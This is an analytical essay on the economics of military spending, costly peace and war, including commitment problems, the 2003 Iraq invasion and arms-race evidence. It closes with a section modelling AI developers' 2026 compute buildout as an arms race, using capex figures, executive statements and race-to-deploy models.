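The world spent 2.5 percent of its GDP on the military in 2025, the highest share since 2009, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm that tracks military spending. The total was $2.9 trillion, or $352 per person. Ukraine spent the largest share of its GDP (40 percent), followed by Algeria (8.8), Israel (7.8), Russia (7.5), Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan (6.5 each) and Armenia (6.1).

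Several of these countries fit the territorial account well. SIPRI attributes most military spending by Algeria and Morocco to the tension between them, especially over Western Sahara. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh. Ukraine, Russia and Israel are harder to use as evidence, because much of their spending paid for fighting rather than deterrence. Ukraine's military burden was 3.7 percent of GDP in 2016. The rest of the top ten, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait and Jordan, fit less well, although Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990.

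Some bitter territorial rivals spend surprisingly little on their militaries. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, yet their burdens that year were 2.3 and 2.9 percent. Taiwan's was 2.1 percent and South Korea's was 2.6 percent. The model can account for these cases. Nuclear weapons make *c* very large for India and Pakistan, the Taiwan Strait lowers *m*, and South Korea, as an American ally, does not have to deter an attack alone. But nobody measures *c*, *m* or μ directly, and a model with three adjustable numbers could account for almost any burden after the fact.

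The burden is also an imperfect measure of how much rivals waste on arming against each other. Nigeria raised its military spending by 55 percent in 2025 as it fought insurgents and extremist groups, which is a different problem from deterring another state. China's spending rose 62 percent in real terms between 2016 and 2025, but its burden, at 1.7 percent, matched its average since 2016 because its economy grew too. Other countries respond to China's forces rather than to that percentage. Japan's burden reached 1.4 percent in 2025, its highest since 1958, in a build-up that SIPRI attributes to concerns about China and North Korea. SIPRI's regional totals also leave out North Korea, Eritrea and Syria, for which it lacks usable figures, so the published ranking may miss some of the most heavily armed countries.

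The war constraint assumes that a state can put all its resources into a breakout. Ukraine managed only 40 percent, even though it was fighting for its survival and received $52 billion in budget support from its partners that year. If 40 percent is the most any state can put into arms, the lowest peaceful arms level at *m* = 0.5 drops from 13 percent to 3.4, and peace remains possible until *m* reaches about 1.7 rather than 0.67. A requirement of 3.4 percent is similar to real military burdens. This proves nothing, because the values of γ, *c* and μ behind it are invented, but it does suggest that the very high arms levels in the example come partly from assuming an impossibly large breakout.

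## When arming ends in war

Two states that cannot promise restraint can keep paying for arms, or they can fight. The standard theory of war does little to explain this choice because it assumes that only war destroys value. In his Harvard dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) objected that distrustful rivals also destroy value when they arm, impose sanctions and extract tribute. In his account, a commitment problem explains why two states do something wasteful, but whether they arm or fight depends on which destroys less value.

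### Fighting to escape the cost of deterrence

Suppose two equal states have combined resources of 100 in every period. Each spends 10 on arms to deter the other, which leaves each with 40. A war would permanently destroy 15 percent of the combined resources, and each state would have an even chance of taking the rest. War is then worth half of 85, or 42.5 per period, to each state. Deterrence works in the sense that neither state can expect an easy victory, but both would still rather fight if they are very patient. If war destroyed 25 percent instead, it would be worth 37.5 and they would stay at peace.

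A costly peace is one that requires so much spending on arms that war can look like the better option. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that when states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than the two spend on arms. If attacking gives an advantage, war can be attractive even when it would destroy more. For example, if either state could win 60 percent of the time by arming for an attack, it would gain by attacking as long as war destroyed less than a third of their combined resources.

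Powell found this reasoning in a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying ready to inflict the greater loss. But he feared that paying for this indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In that case, he wrote, the United States would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. The United States never started such a war, so the letter is evidence only that a president weighed the argument.

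Coe concluded from costly peace that outsiders who prevent a war by raising the losses from fighting can leave both sides poorer. If outsiders raised the destruction in the example from 15 to 25 percent, the states would stay at peace with 40 each instead of fighting for an expected 42.5 each. In the standard theory, at least one side always regrets a war as soon as it starts, and outsiders who prevent it this way benefit both sides.

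The 42.5 averages 85 for the winner and nothing for the loser, and using it means treating each state as a single person. People who would die in the war might reasonably prefer the 40. Both figures are also below the 50 each state would have if the two could trust each other to disarm. This is why Coe still traced costly peace to the usual causes of war, commitment problems and private information.

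A war can save on arms even if the loser survives. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argued in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that the rewards of fighting compound when an advantage over an opponent today carries over to tomorrow. A state that settles today gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. In Skaperdas's two-period example, that advantage was total because the winner had no one left to arm against, but a partial advantage can also justify a war if it lasts long enough.

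Garfinkel and Syropoulos added trade to this argument in their 2025 paper. War cuts off trade, so rivals who sell each other very different goods have more to lose by fighting. Trade brings the largest combined gains when the two countries have similar resources, but evenly matched countries also spend the most on arms, so they have the most to save by fighting. When war is only moderately destructive and the goods are too similar for trade to matter much, armed peace is stable only between countries of quite different sizes.

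### Containment and war in Iraq

Coe's main historical case is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, no-fly zones, weapons inspections, occasional air strikes and troops stationed nearby. Coe classed all this as a kind of arming. Containment improved American prospects in any future war and slowed Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons, but it burdened both countries every year.

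In each period of his model, the United States decides whether to contain Iraq, then either attacks or offers a settlement. Iraq can accept or fight. If it accepts, it can also try to build a nuclear weapon, with some chance of success before the next period. Coe made four assumptions about the real situation:

- If left alone, Iraq would wait for nuclear weapons before challenging the United States.
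- The United States would rather go to war than let Iraq pursue those weapons freely.
- Without containment, Iraq would accept any deal to give up the weapons and then cheat, because it would probably succeed before anyone caught it.
- Under containment, Iraq's chance of success is so low that it gains little by trying.

Together, these rule out both a deal and American toleration of the weapons program. That leaves containment and war, and the model predicts whichever brings the two countries the smaller combined loss.

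Coe argued that containing Iraq had become more expensive than going to war. Iraq used its oil contracts to reward France, China and Russia for opposing the sanctions, and many of its neighbors traded with it illegally. By 2002 the United States would have had to compensate those neighbors and enforce the restrictions largely alone. The sanctions had also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and much of the world blamed the United States. Meanwhile, war looked cheaper every year because American forces were improving and Iraq's were decaying.

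He found only two reasonably comprehensive estimates based on what people knew before the invasion. The economist William Nordhaus put the cost of a war at between $100 billion and $2 trillion. Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel put it at $100 billion to $870 billion, compared with $300 billion to $700 billion for containment. Neither study included diplomatic or political costs, and the second assumed that containment would cost as much in the future as it had on average in the past.

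These ranges overlap so much that either choice could have been cheaper. Coe inferred that the choice depended on the beliefs of the people in power. That is plausible, but it weakens the test considerably. Several senior officials had publicly called for war with Iraq before they took office, so they may have thought war was cheap because they already wanted it.

The timing of the war is also hard for Coe's model to explain. By his account, containment was collapsing and hopes of a coup against Saddam Hussein had faded by 1999. To explain the four-year delay, he pointed to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which made the American public willing to consider an unprovoked war. This may well be right, but it relies on domestic politics, which his model leaves out by treating the United States as a single decision-maker. Coe did not consider his evidence conclusive.

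### A rival that will be stronger later

War can also come from a power shift, in which one side grows stronger relative to the other and cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Armies, economies and alliances all change, so a settlement that reflects today's strength may not last. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it won't exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

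Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 in every period and both have a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 10 today. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, and a war costs each of them 1, so war is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. Now suppose B's chance of winning falls by *D* from the next period on.

A wants to avoid a war today, because its position is about to improve. The most it can hand over immediately is the whole of today's prize, worth 1. After that, A will be strong enough to push B down to what B could get by fighting, which will be 10(0.5 − *D*) − 1 = 4 − 10*D*. If B keeps the peace, it can therefore expect at most

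1 + 0.9(4 − 10*D*) = 4.6 − 9*D*.

B prefers to fight now if this is less than 4, which happens when *D* is more than about 0.067. A drop of about 7 percentage points in its chance of winning is therefore enough to make B attack, even though the two sides would lose a fifth of what is at stake by fighting.

The threshold is low because A makes all the later offers and keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Those savings total 2, and the table shows what happens if B can count on some of them.

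| Who keeps the later savings from peace | Drop in B's odds that leads to war |
|---|---|
| A keeps everything | 7 points |
| They share equally | 17 points |
| B keeps everything | 27 points |

The last row corresponds to Powell's general condition that war is certain when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side has received the value of its best alternative to a deal. A drop of 7 to 27 points leads to war only if A will bargain hard once it is strong.

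Whether the shift leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. If B's odds fell by 12 points at once, B would attack under A's hard bargaining. If they fell by 6 points in each of two periods, A could keep the peace by giving B 94 percent of the prize in the first period and 88 percent in the second. B would accept this even though it foresees getting only 28 percent afterward, because the two large early shares make up for the later loss.

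How much A can give B today also matters. If A could borrow enough to give B two prizes' worth today instead of one, B would tolerate a drop of nearly 18 points. If today's prize were only half its usual size, a drop of 4 points would lead to war. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, uses this kind of shortage to explain why coups are more likely in bad economic times, when the government has less to offer the people who might overthrow it.

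He also raised a good objection to the whole mechanism, that it may need larger shifts in power than have occurred in history. A state that sees its odds falling can usually buy more guns, which should offset at least part of the decline. But those guns cost money, so a state that arms to cancel a power shift may avoid a sudden war and end up in a costly peace instead.

A settlement can also shift power itself. A state that gains a mountain pass or a fortified border is better placed to demand more later, as Germany was after it gained Czechoslovakia's fortified border at Munich in 1938. Fearon showed in 1996 that a long series of such concessions can remain peaceful if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's analysis, the danger of war comes from a concession that changes the balance abruptly.

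Powell used the 1930s to argue that uncertainty alone cannot explain some wars. In the standard model of uncertainty, a state that knew what its rival would accept would always concede that much, since doing so avoids the losses of war. Yet Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler's wish to annex land in the east. Powell concluded that Britain and Germany would probably have fought even with complete information, though he acknowledged that this judgment is counterfactual.

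### Arming in secret

A state can try to shift power by secretly building weapons. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programs that governments choose to start, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see such a program, its threat to attack before the weapons are ready should deter the government from starting. If the rival can't see it, the government may start the program hoping to finish in secret. Knowing this, the rival may attack on ambiguous evidence and sometimes hit a country that had no such program.

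Debs and Monteiro also used the Iraq War as their example, but they disagree with Coe about its cause. Coe doubted that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons could have caused the war, because Iraq could have removed that uncertainty by letting inspectors look for weapons factories anywhere, for as long as they liked. When American forces began to gather in the region, Saddam did let the inspectors back in and cooperated more than he had for years, but the United States invaded anyway. Coe thought the invasion made little sense if the problem was missing information, but plenty of sense if the American government had already decided to stop paying for containment.

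But other parts of Coe's argument make inspections look less reliable. He argued that Iraq could have cheated on a deal, noting that inspectors had missed major parts of its weapons programs despite years of intrusive monitoring. The inspectors learned of those parts only when the programs' director happened to defect after a family quarrel. Officials who remembered that episode had some reason to discount a clean inspection report in 2003. The two explanations may also overlap more than Coe allowed, because watching a rival who might arm in secret is expensive, and that expense was much of what made peace with Iraq costly.

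### Why arms levels may be unpredictable

Even without secrets, a state may be unable to predict how heavily its rival will arm. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms simultaneously in each period, then see both forces and decide whether to fight. If war is extremely costly, they never fight. If it costs very little, they fight even when evenly matched, to avoid future spending on arms. At costs in between, war breaks out at a random time, possibly after a very long peace.

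The randomness arises because each country is tempted to spend less on arms. Suppose each kept its arms at a fixed level and they never fought. As long as war is fairly costly, either could save money by trimming its forces slightly without making an attack on it worthwhile. But if both kept trimming, one would eventually do better to arm heavily and attack. No fixed level of arms is stable, so each country has to vary its choice unpredictably.

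Jackson and Morelli proved that this variation always includes three kinds of force. "Doves" arm lightly, never attack and sometimes suffer an attack. "Hawks" arm heavily and sometimes attack doves. "Deterrents" would be a waste of money against a dove but are strong enough to discourage a hawk from attacking. War happens when one country has chosen to be a hawk and the other a dove.

Powell's 1993 model led to permanent peace because his states took turns arming, and each knew that its rival would see its choice and could respond before it could adjust again. According to Jackson and Morelli, war becomes inevitable once a country can still change some part of its forces while its rival is responding. Fearon's states also arm at the same time, yet they can settle on a steady level of arms. Garfinkel and Syropoulos attributed this to a second dispute between his states, over issues separate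 from territory. A state that cuts its arms in his model loses ground on those issues, so it gains less from cutting.

More effective weapons make war less frequent in Jackson and Morelli's model, because both countries are more likely to choose forces that offset each other. They may still end up worse off because they spend more on arms. A better chance of negotiating a binding settlement makes peace more likely overall, but it also widens the gaps between countries' arms levels, so war is more likely whenever negotiation is unavailable. Jackson and Morelli found the same pattern in data on countries from 1816 to 2000. Many other things changed over that period, so the match is only weak support for the model.

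### When attackers have the advantage

Bressler and colleagues found that a larger offensive advantage makes peace more expensive. They also examined what happens once peace is impossible, and found that welfare follows a U-shape as the offensive advantage grows. States do best when defenders have a large advantage, worst when the offensive advantage is intermediate, and somewhat better again when attackers have a large advantage.

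They gave two reasons for the recovery. First, an extra tank or regiment matters most when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage. Once attacking first matters more than having the larger army, states that expect war put fewer resources into their armies. Second, attackers with a large advantage tend to win quickly, whereas evenly balanced campaigns drag on.

The earlier example of the war constraint shows how much depends on what the winner gains. Victory was worth 1.6 per period in that example, so an even fight was worth 0.8 to each state. Even the most heavily armed peace was worth 1.03, so a larger offensive advantage left both states worse off but did not lead to war. If the winner instead values the loser's territory as highly as its own resources, μ rises from 0.2 to 1 and an even fight is worth 1.20.

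| Offensive advantage (*m*) | Lowest peaceful arms level | Value of peace | Value of an even fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| above about 0.30 | none | | 1.20 |

As *m* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, each state's payoff falls from 1.32 to 0.90. A small further increase makes peace impossible, and the expected payoff rises to 1.20. If faster campaigns also halved the cost of war, it would reach 1.30, slightly below the 1.32 each state received when defenders were safest. At *m* = 0.25, both states would expect more from an even fight than from peace, but they can remain at peace because neither gains by attacking alone, since a lone attacker would win only 46 percent of the time.

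Bressler and colleagues saw this pattern in the unification of Japan and China. Japanese warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better military organization then let three successive leaders unite the country, which began a long and prosperous peace around 1600. In China, after more than two centuries of fighting, better siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years. Only the Japanese case clearly shows a lasting gain. Japan's Tokugawa government survived until 1868, but the Qin dynasty fell amid widespread revolts about fifteen years after it unified China, so its victory did not free it for long from the need to arm.

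The paper urges caution about this result because governments tend to overestimate the attacker's advantage. Japan expected quick victories in Korea in 1592 and China in 1937, as did Germany in the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq in Iran in 1980. Each war turned into years of attrition. A leader who believes that attackers have a large advantage will expect a war on the right-hand side of the U, but if that belief is wrong, the country may get one in the middle, where wars are longest and most destructive. The paper also prefers voluntary federation, which ends the need for arms without a war.

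### Do arms races come before wars?

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 percent) became wars. Of the other 71 disputes, three (4 percent) did.

Critics soon objected that many of Wallace's wars were pairs of countries fighting in the same two world wars, so counting each pair separately made a few events look like many. Paul Diehl changed both the list of disputes and the measure of a build-up in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), and most of the effect disappeared. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his study began without a mutual build-up. Susan Sample compared the competing methods in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and again found a link between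 build-ups and war, though nuclear weapons were an important exception.

Even a reliable link between arms races and wars would not show that the races cause the wars. Two countries that want the same territory have a reason to arm and a reason to fight, and they might do both even if arming had no effect on the risk of war. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races occur mainly between established rivals, and that among such rivals, arms races still go together with a higher risk of war. Comparing rivals with other rivals removes only part of the problem, because the most bitter rivalries probably produce both more arms and more wars.

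The theories make the figures even harder to interpret. If costly peace is a common cause of war, heavy spending should often come before fighting, and it would be part of the cause. If a power shift is the cause, the declining side may attack before the rival's build-up is large enough to count as an arms race. And if arms deter attack, they will keep many confrontations from becoming serious disputes, so studies like Wallace's, which start from a list of disputes, will miss them.

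## Computing power as an armament

AI developers compete for compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models. A developer with more compute can usually train a more capable model and serve more customers, so its position depends partly on how much its rivals have bought. Compute resembles arms in that respect, but it also earns money, so heavy spending on it may involve little waste.

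### How much companies are buying

Five American companies planned up to $828 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
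| SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI | up to $88 billion |

The total is close to the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defense this fiscal year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, counted Oracle instead of SpaceX and found that the five companies' spending rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025.

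Company totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. For example, only about $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, instead measured U.S. spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. This comes to roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. The world spends the same share of its GDP on its militaries. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the buildout to average 3.6 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

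Spending is an imperfect measure of computing capacity because chips keep improving, so analysts often convert all AI chips into equivalents of one Nvidia processor, the H100. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Together they needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI, the research group that produced the count, estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a temporary lull between chip generations.

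Most of this capacity belongs to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Everyone else, including every Chinese company, owned the remaining 29 percent or so. Chinese developers may be able to use more than China owns, since they can also rent compute abroad.

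### What executives fear

In September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that wasting "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly. He said a company that planned for superintelligence in five years would be "out of position" if it proved possible in three (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, also warned against waiting. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) quotes her as saying, "By the time you need it, it's too late."

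Long lead times help explain this fear. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, so companies have to order computing power before they know how much customers will want or what their rivals have ordered. A company that falls behind may need just as long to catch up. In the contest model, slow rearmament makes restraint harder to sustain because a side that falls behind can't catch up quickly.

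Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, worries more about buying too much compute. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported his reasoning in February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and if that continued it could soon reach $1 trillion. But if Anthropic bought compute on that assumption and revenue came to only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Amodei therefore accepted that Anthropic might not be able to meet all demand for its AI, though he said it was still buying about as much compute as the biggest players.

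The two executives may simply face different losses if they are wrong, since Meta has a large advertising business to absorb a bad bet, while Anthropic depends on selling AI. Amodei also feels the pressure that Zuckerberg described, and said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian countries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things". Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* includes that remark and one from September 2026 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman was comfortable with his own company's plans but worried about the world's, and saw signs of "unsustainable silliness" among new companies that rent out compute.

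Altman's view fits the contest model, in which spending that is sensible for each side is wasteful overall, but it also fits ordinary overconfidence. All of these executives had reasons to say what they did, since those who spend heavily need patient investors and those who spend less need to explain why. Zuckerberg's remark is still informative because he was willing to risk a very large loss to avoid falling behind.

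### How closely compute resembles arms

Computing power lasts longer than the soldiers in Powell's model, who must be paid again every period, but not forever, like the missiles in Fearon's. Google told investors that about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centers, which last between seven and 40 years.

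A lead in compute disappears sooner than the equipment wears out. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that held the record two years ago and never expanded would now have less than a tenth of the leader's capacity, though its chips would still work as well as ever. Warships similarly lose value when a rival launches better ones.

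In the contest model, when compute becomes obsolete faster, each side owns less of it but spends the same amount each year. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100 every year, and ignore interest. If compute loses half its value each year, each side holds 50 units and spends 25 a year to replace what it loses. If compute loses only a quarter of its value, each side holds 100 units and still spends 25 a year. These figures apply once both stocks have stopped growing. In the AI race, much of today's spending still adds to the stock instead of replacing lost value, so a single year's total could be a poor guide to the long-run cost.

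Rivals can see much of the build-up, because listed companies announce their spending plans and Epoch AI tracks the capacity, owners and users of the largest sites. They have more trouble finding out what a data center is being used for, so a company could probably surprise them more easily with a model it had trained than with the number of chips it had.

Private ownership is a bigger departure from the arming models. Companies cannot conquer each other with data centers, so the war constraint has no direct counterpart between them. They also answer to investors, because a company cannot raise taxes as a government preparing for war can, and has to persuade someone to lend it money or buy its shares. In the third quarter, all of the five companies in the table except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected in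 June that five of the largest spenders would together reach this point that quarter. In late October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

AI companies rent compute to their competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a large data center that belongs to SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic. SpaceX therefore earns rent from a rival's effort to compete with it. An army would not rent its tanks to an enemy, and the guns-versus-butter models leave out such rentals.

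Who counts as a contestant also depends on whether the race is between companies or countries. When American companies try to outspend each other, some of what they build may be wasteful duplication for them. But the same data centers increase the compute available in the United States, so the American government gains ground on China while customers and investors pay much of the bill.

### Spending that pays for itself

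In the basic contest, each of two equal rivals spends a quarter of the prize γ and gets nothing for it except its share. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a share *v* of every dollar spent on compute comes back as revenue from customers. Each dollar of compute then really costs only 1 − *v*, so the two rivals keep buying until

γ/(4*a*) = 1 − *v*.

Each therefore spends γ/(4(1 − *v*)). To find the net loss, multiply this spending by the share that does not come back, 1 − *v*. The result is γ/4, whatever the value of *v*. For a prize of 100:

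| Share that comes back (*v*) | Each spends | Revenue from compute | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 250 | 225 | 25 |

Revenue from compute lowers its net cost as a weapon, and each side responds by buying more until its net loss is the same as before. A buildout ten times as large can therefore waste the same amount as the smaller one, so the $828 billion total does not measure the cost of racing.

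The calculation depends on what counts as revenue. If a customer leaves one company for another, that customer's money is part of the prize and should not be counted again in *v*. Similarly, when Anthropic rents a data center from SpaceX, SpaceX records revenue, but the same money is part of Anthropic's spending on the race. For the industry as a whole, *v* should include only money from outside it.

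A constant *v* is also unrealistic, because the first data centers probably serve the most valuable uses and later ones earn less. Suppose instead that *a* units of compute earn 20√*a* from customers. A company with no rivals would buy 100 units and earn 200, for a profit of 100. If two such companies also divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their compute, each buys about 146 units. The extra 46 units cost 46 and bring in another 41 in revenue, so racing costs each company only about 4.

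With a prize of 1,000, each would buy about 466 units, and racing would leave each 134 worse off. The prize is ten times as large, but the loss is about 31 times as large, because each additional unit earns less from customers. Anyone who thinks the winner of the AI race will gain enormous power should therefore expect more waste than current profits suggest.

The cost of racing is what each company spends beyond what it would choose if its rivals stood still and there were no market share to win or lose, minus any revenue from that extra spending. Nobody can observe this cost directly. The four largest spenders raised their planned spending from at least $640 billion in January 2026 to $720–740 billion by October, but growing demand would have led them to raise their plans even without rivalry. Their reactions to each other may not reveal much either, because when two sides in a contest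 are nearly equal, a small change in one side's arms hardly affects how much the other should buy.

### A race with a finish line

Zuckerberg's fear of being late for superintelligence suggests a different model, in which companies invest to reach a goal first. Economists developed such models to study patent races. In a simple version, a company's chance of making the discovery at any moment is proportional to its spending. Its chance of being first is then its share of total spending, the same formula as in the contest model. But spending also makes the discovery come sooner, which may be valuable in itself. The race also ends when someone wins, whereas arming can continue as long as the rivalry does.

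Uncertainty should make investors in such a race more cautious. Suppose a company can build a data center for 100, and that it will turn out to be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chances. The company will know which in a year. Building today brings an expected profit of 20. By waiting, the company can avoid the bad outcome and keep an even chance of making 80 next year, which is worth 36 today if the discount factor δ is 0.9. It should therefore wait, unless the chance that a rival will take the opportunity in the meantime is above 44 percent.

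Preemption means acting early to stop a rival from getting there first. Tan (2025) pointed out in *The Suicide Region* that fear of preemption does not always make rivals act early. In a 2002 model by Helen Weeds, enough uncertainty can lead both rivals to delay. AI companies are not waiting, so either they see less value in waiting than that model would suggest, or they are more afraid of coming second.

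*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the fear of coming second with two companies that each decide when to release an AI model. Quality improves with time, but the first company to release gets the larger share of the market. If each year of work closes 63 percent of the gap between a model's current quality and the maximum possible, and future profits lose about 10 percent of their value per year, a company with no rival would release after about 2.4 years, at 91 percent of that maximum.

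If two companies compete and the first to release gets 60 percent of the market, the earliest release comes after about 0.7 years, at 51 percent quality. If the first gets 80 percent, it comes after about ten weeks, at 18 percent quality. Qi's formal result has both companies release at the early date, but the worked example in the same preprint has the second company wait the full 2.4 years. The example makes more sense, because a company that has already lost the lead has no reason to hurry. The companies in this model choose only a release date, so racing makes them sacrifice quality rather than money. The model therefore explains hasty releases better than it explains an $828 billion buildout.

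Tan added a shared hazard, meaning a danger created by one developer's AI that would also harm its rivals. Suppose that deploying an AI costs 10, that it has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that an unsafe one does harm worth 100 to each side. The first to deploy a safe AI gets its whole value. If that value is 20, deploying first is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14.

Coming second is worth −20, since the follower suffers the same expected harm and receives nothing. So each side would rather deploy first, even though both would be better off if neither deployed.

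With these numbers, deploying first beats coming second whenever the AI is worth more than 12.5, but it is worth doing for its own sake only above 37.5. Tan called the gap between those values the "suicide region". Doubling the harm to 200 raises the upper limit to 62.5. The lower limit stays the same because a company expects the same harm whether it comes first or second. A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives itself an 80 percent chance of building a safe AI and its rival only 60 percent. With the original harm of 100, it would give up 10 to deploy first even if the AI were worthless, because that reduces the expected harm from 40 to 20.

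The harm cancels out only if the rival is about to deploy anyway. If the rival would also hold back, the choice is between −14 and 0, and the harm counts in full. Tan's model therefore describes two sides that have already given up on restraint, and doesn't explain why restraint fails. The paper's starting question is why uncertainty does not cause delay, but neither limit includes a measure of uncertainty, so the model leaves out what either side could learn by waiting.

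A finish line also matters less if the runner-up does well. In the example with a harm of 100, the suicide region disappears once the follower can expect 40 percent of the value. So far latecomers have not done badly. Several companies have held the record for the largest data center, and the others have kept building. Shontell (2026) reported in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are taking business from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of those models are Chinese, and one of their developers, Moonshot AI, gets 70 percent of its usage from outside China.

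These market shares fit a contest better than a winner-takes-all race, but they are weak evidence about the future. Tan expects the follower's share to be close to zero only once an AI can speed up its own development. If that is right, companies might share the market until one of them takes nearly all of it. Companies that expect this would race now, whatever their current market shares.

### Customers and overbuilding

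Demand for compute is strong. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, grew by 48 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Analysts have begun to trim their spending forecasts, but companies that rent out AI chips say they have customers lined up for years (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Federal Reserve economists also attribute the boom to current and expected demand for AI. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so a large part of the buildout is a bet on future customers.

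That bet could fail. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, thinks the boom will most likely end in massive destruction of capital in the United States, because cheap Chinese models will make it hard to charge much for AI. Porat disagreed, pointing to strong demand and a shortage of capacity. International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) describes a study that forecast $3.6 trillion in revenue for data center owners through 2030, only 42% of the $8.5 trillion they would need to earn the return the study assumed. Google's cloud revenue has just doubled in a year, so a forecast that far ahead deserves little confidence.

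Even a reliable forecast would not settle whether the companies are racing. If the data centers lose money, their owners may have overspent to keep up with rivals, or they may have misjudged how much customers would pay. If the data centers make money, the companies may still have raced, since the loss in the illustration is 25 even when 90 percent of the spending is recovered. Amodei's caution suggests ordinary investment, because he limits his purchases by the revenue he expects. Zuckerberg's willingness to risk a couple of hundred billion dollars looks more like arming, but a company without rivals might take the same risk if it expected superintelligence to be valuable enough.

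Furman used a Federal Reserve model to estimate the buildout's effect on the American economy so far. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About three-quarters of the additional spending went on imports, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the effect was about 0.6 percent. These figures reflect extra demand and exclude any benefit from using the data centers. In the same model, spending the same amount on missiles, with the same share of imports, would raise GDP by about as much. Furman sees signs that AI is making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

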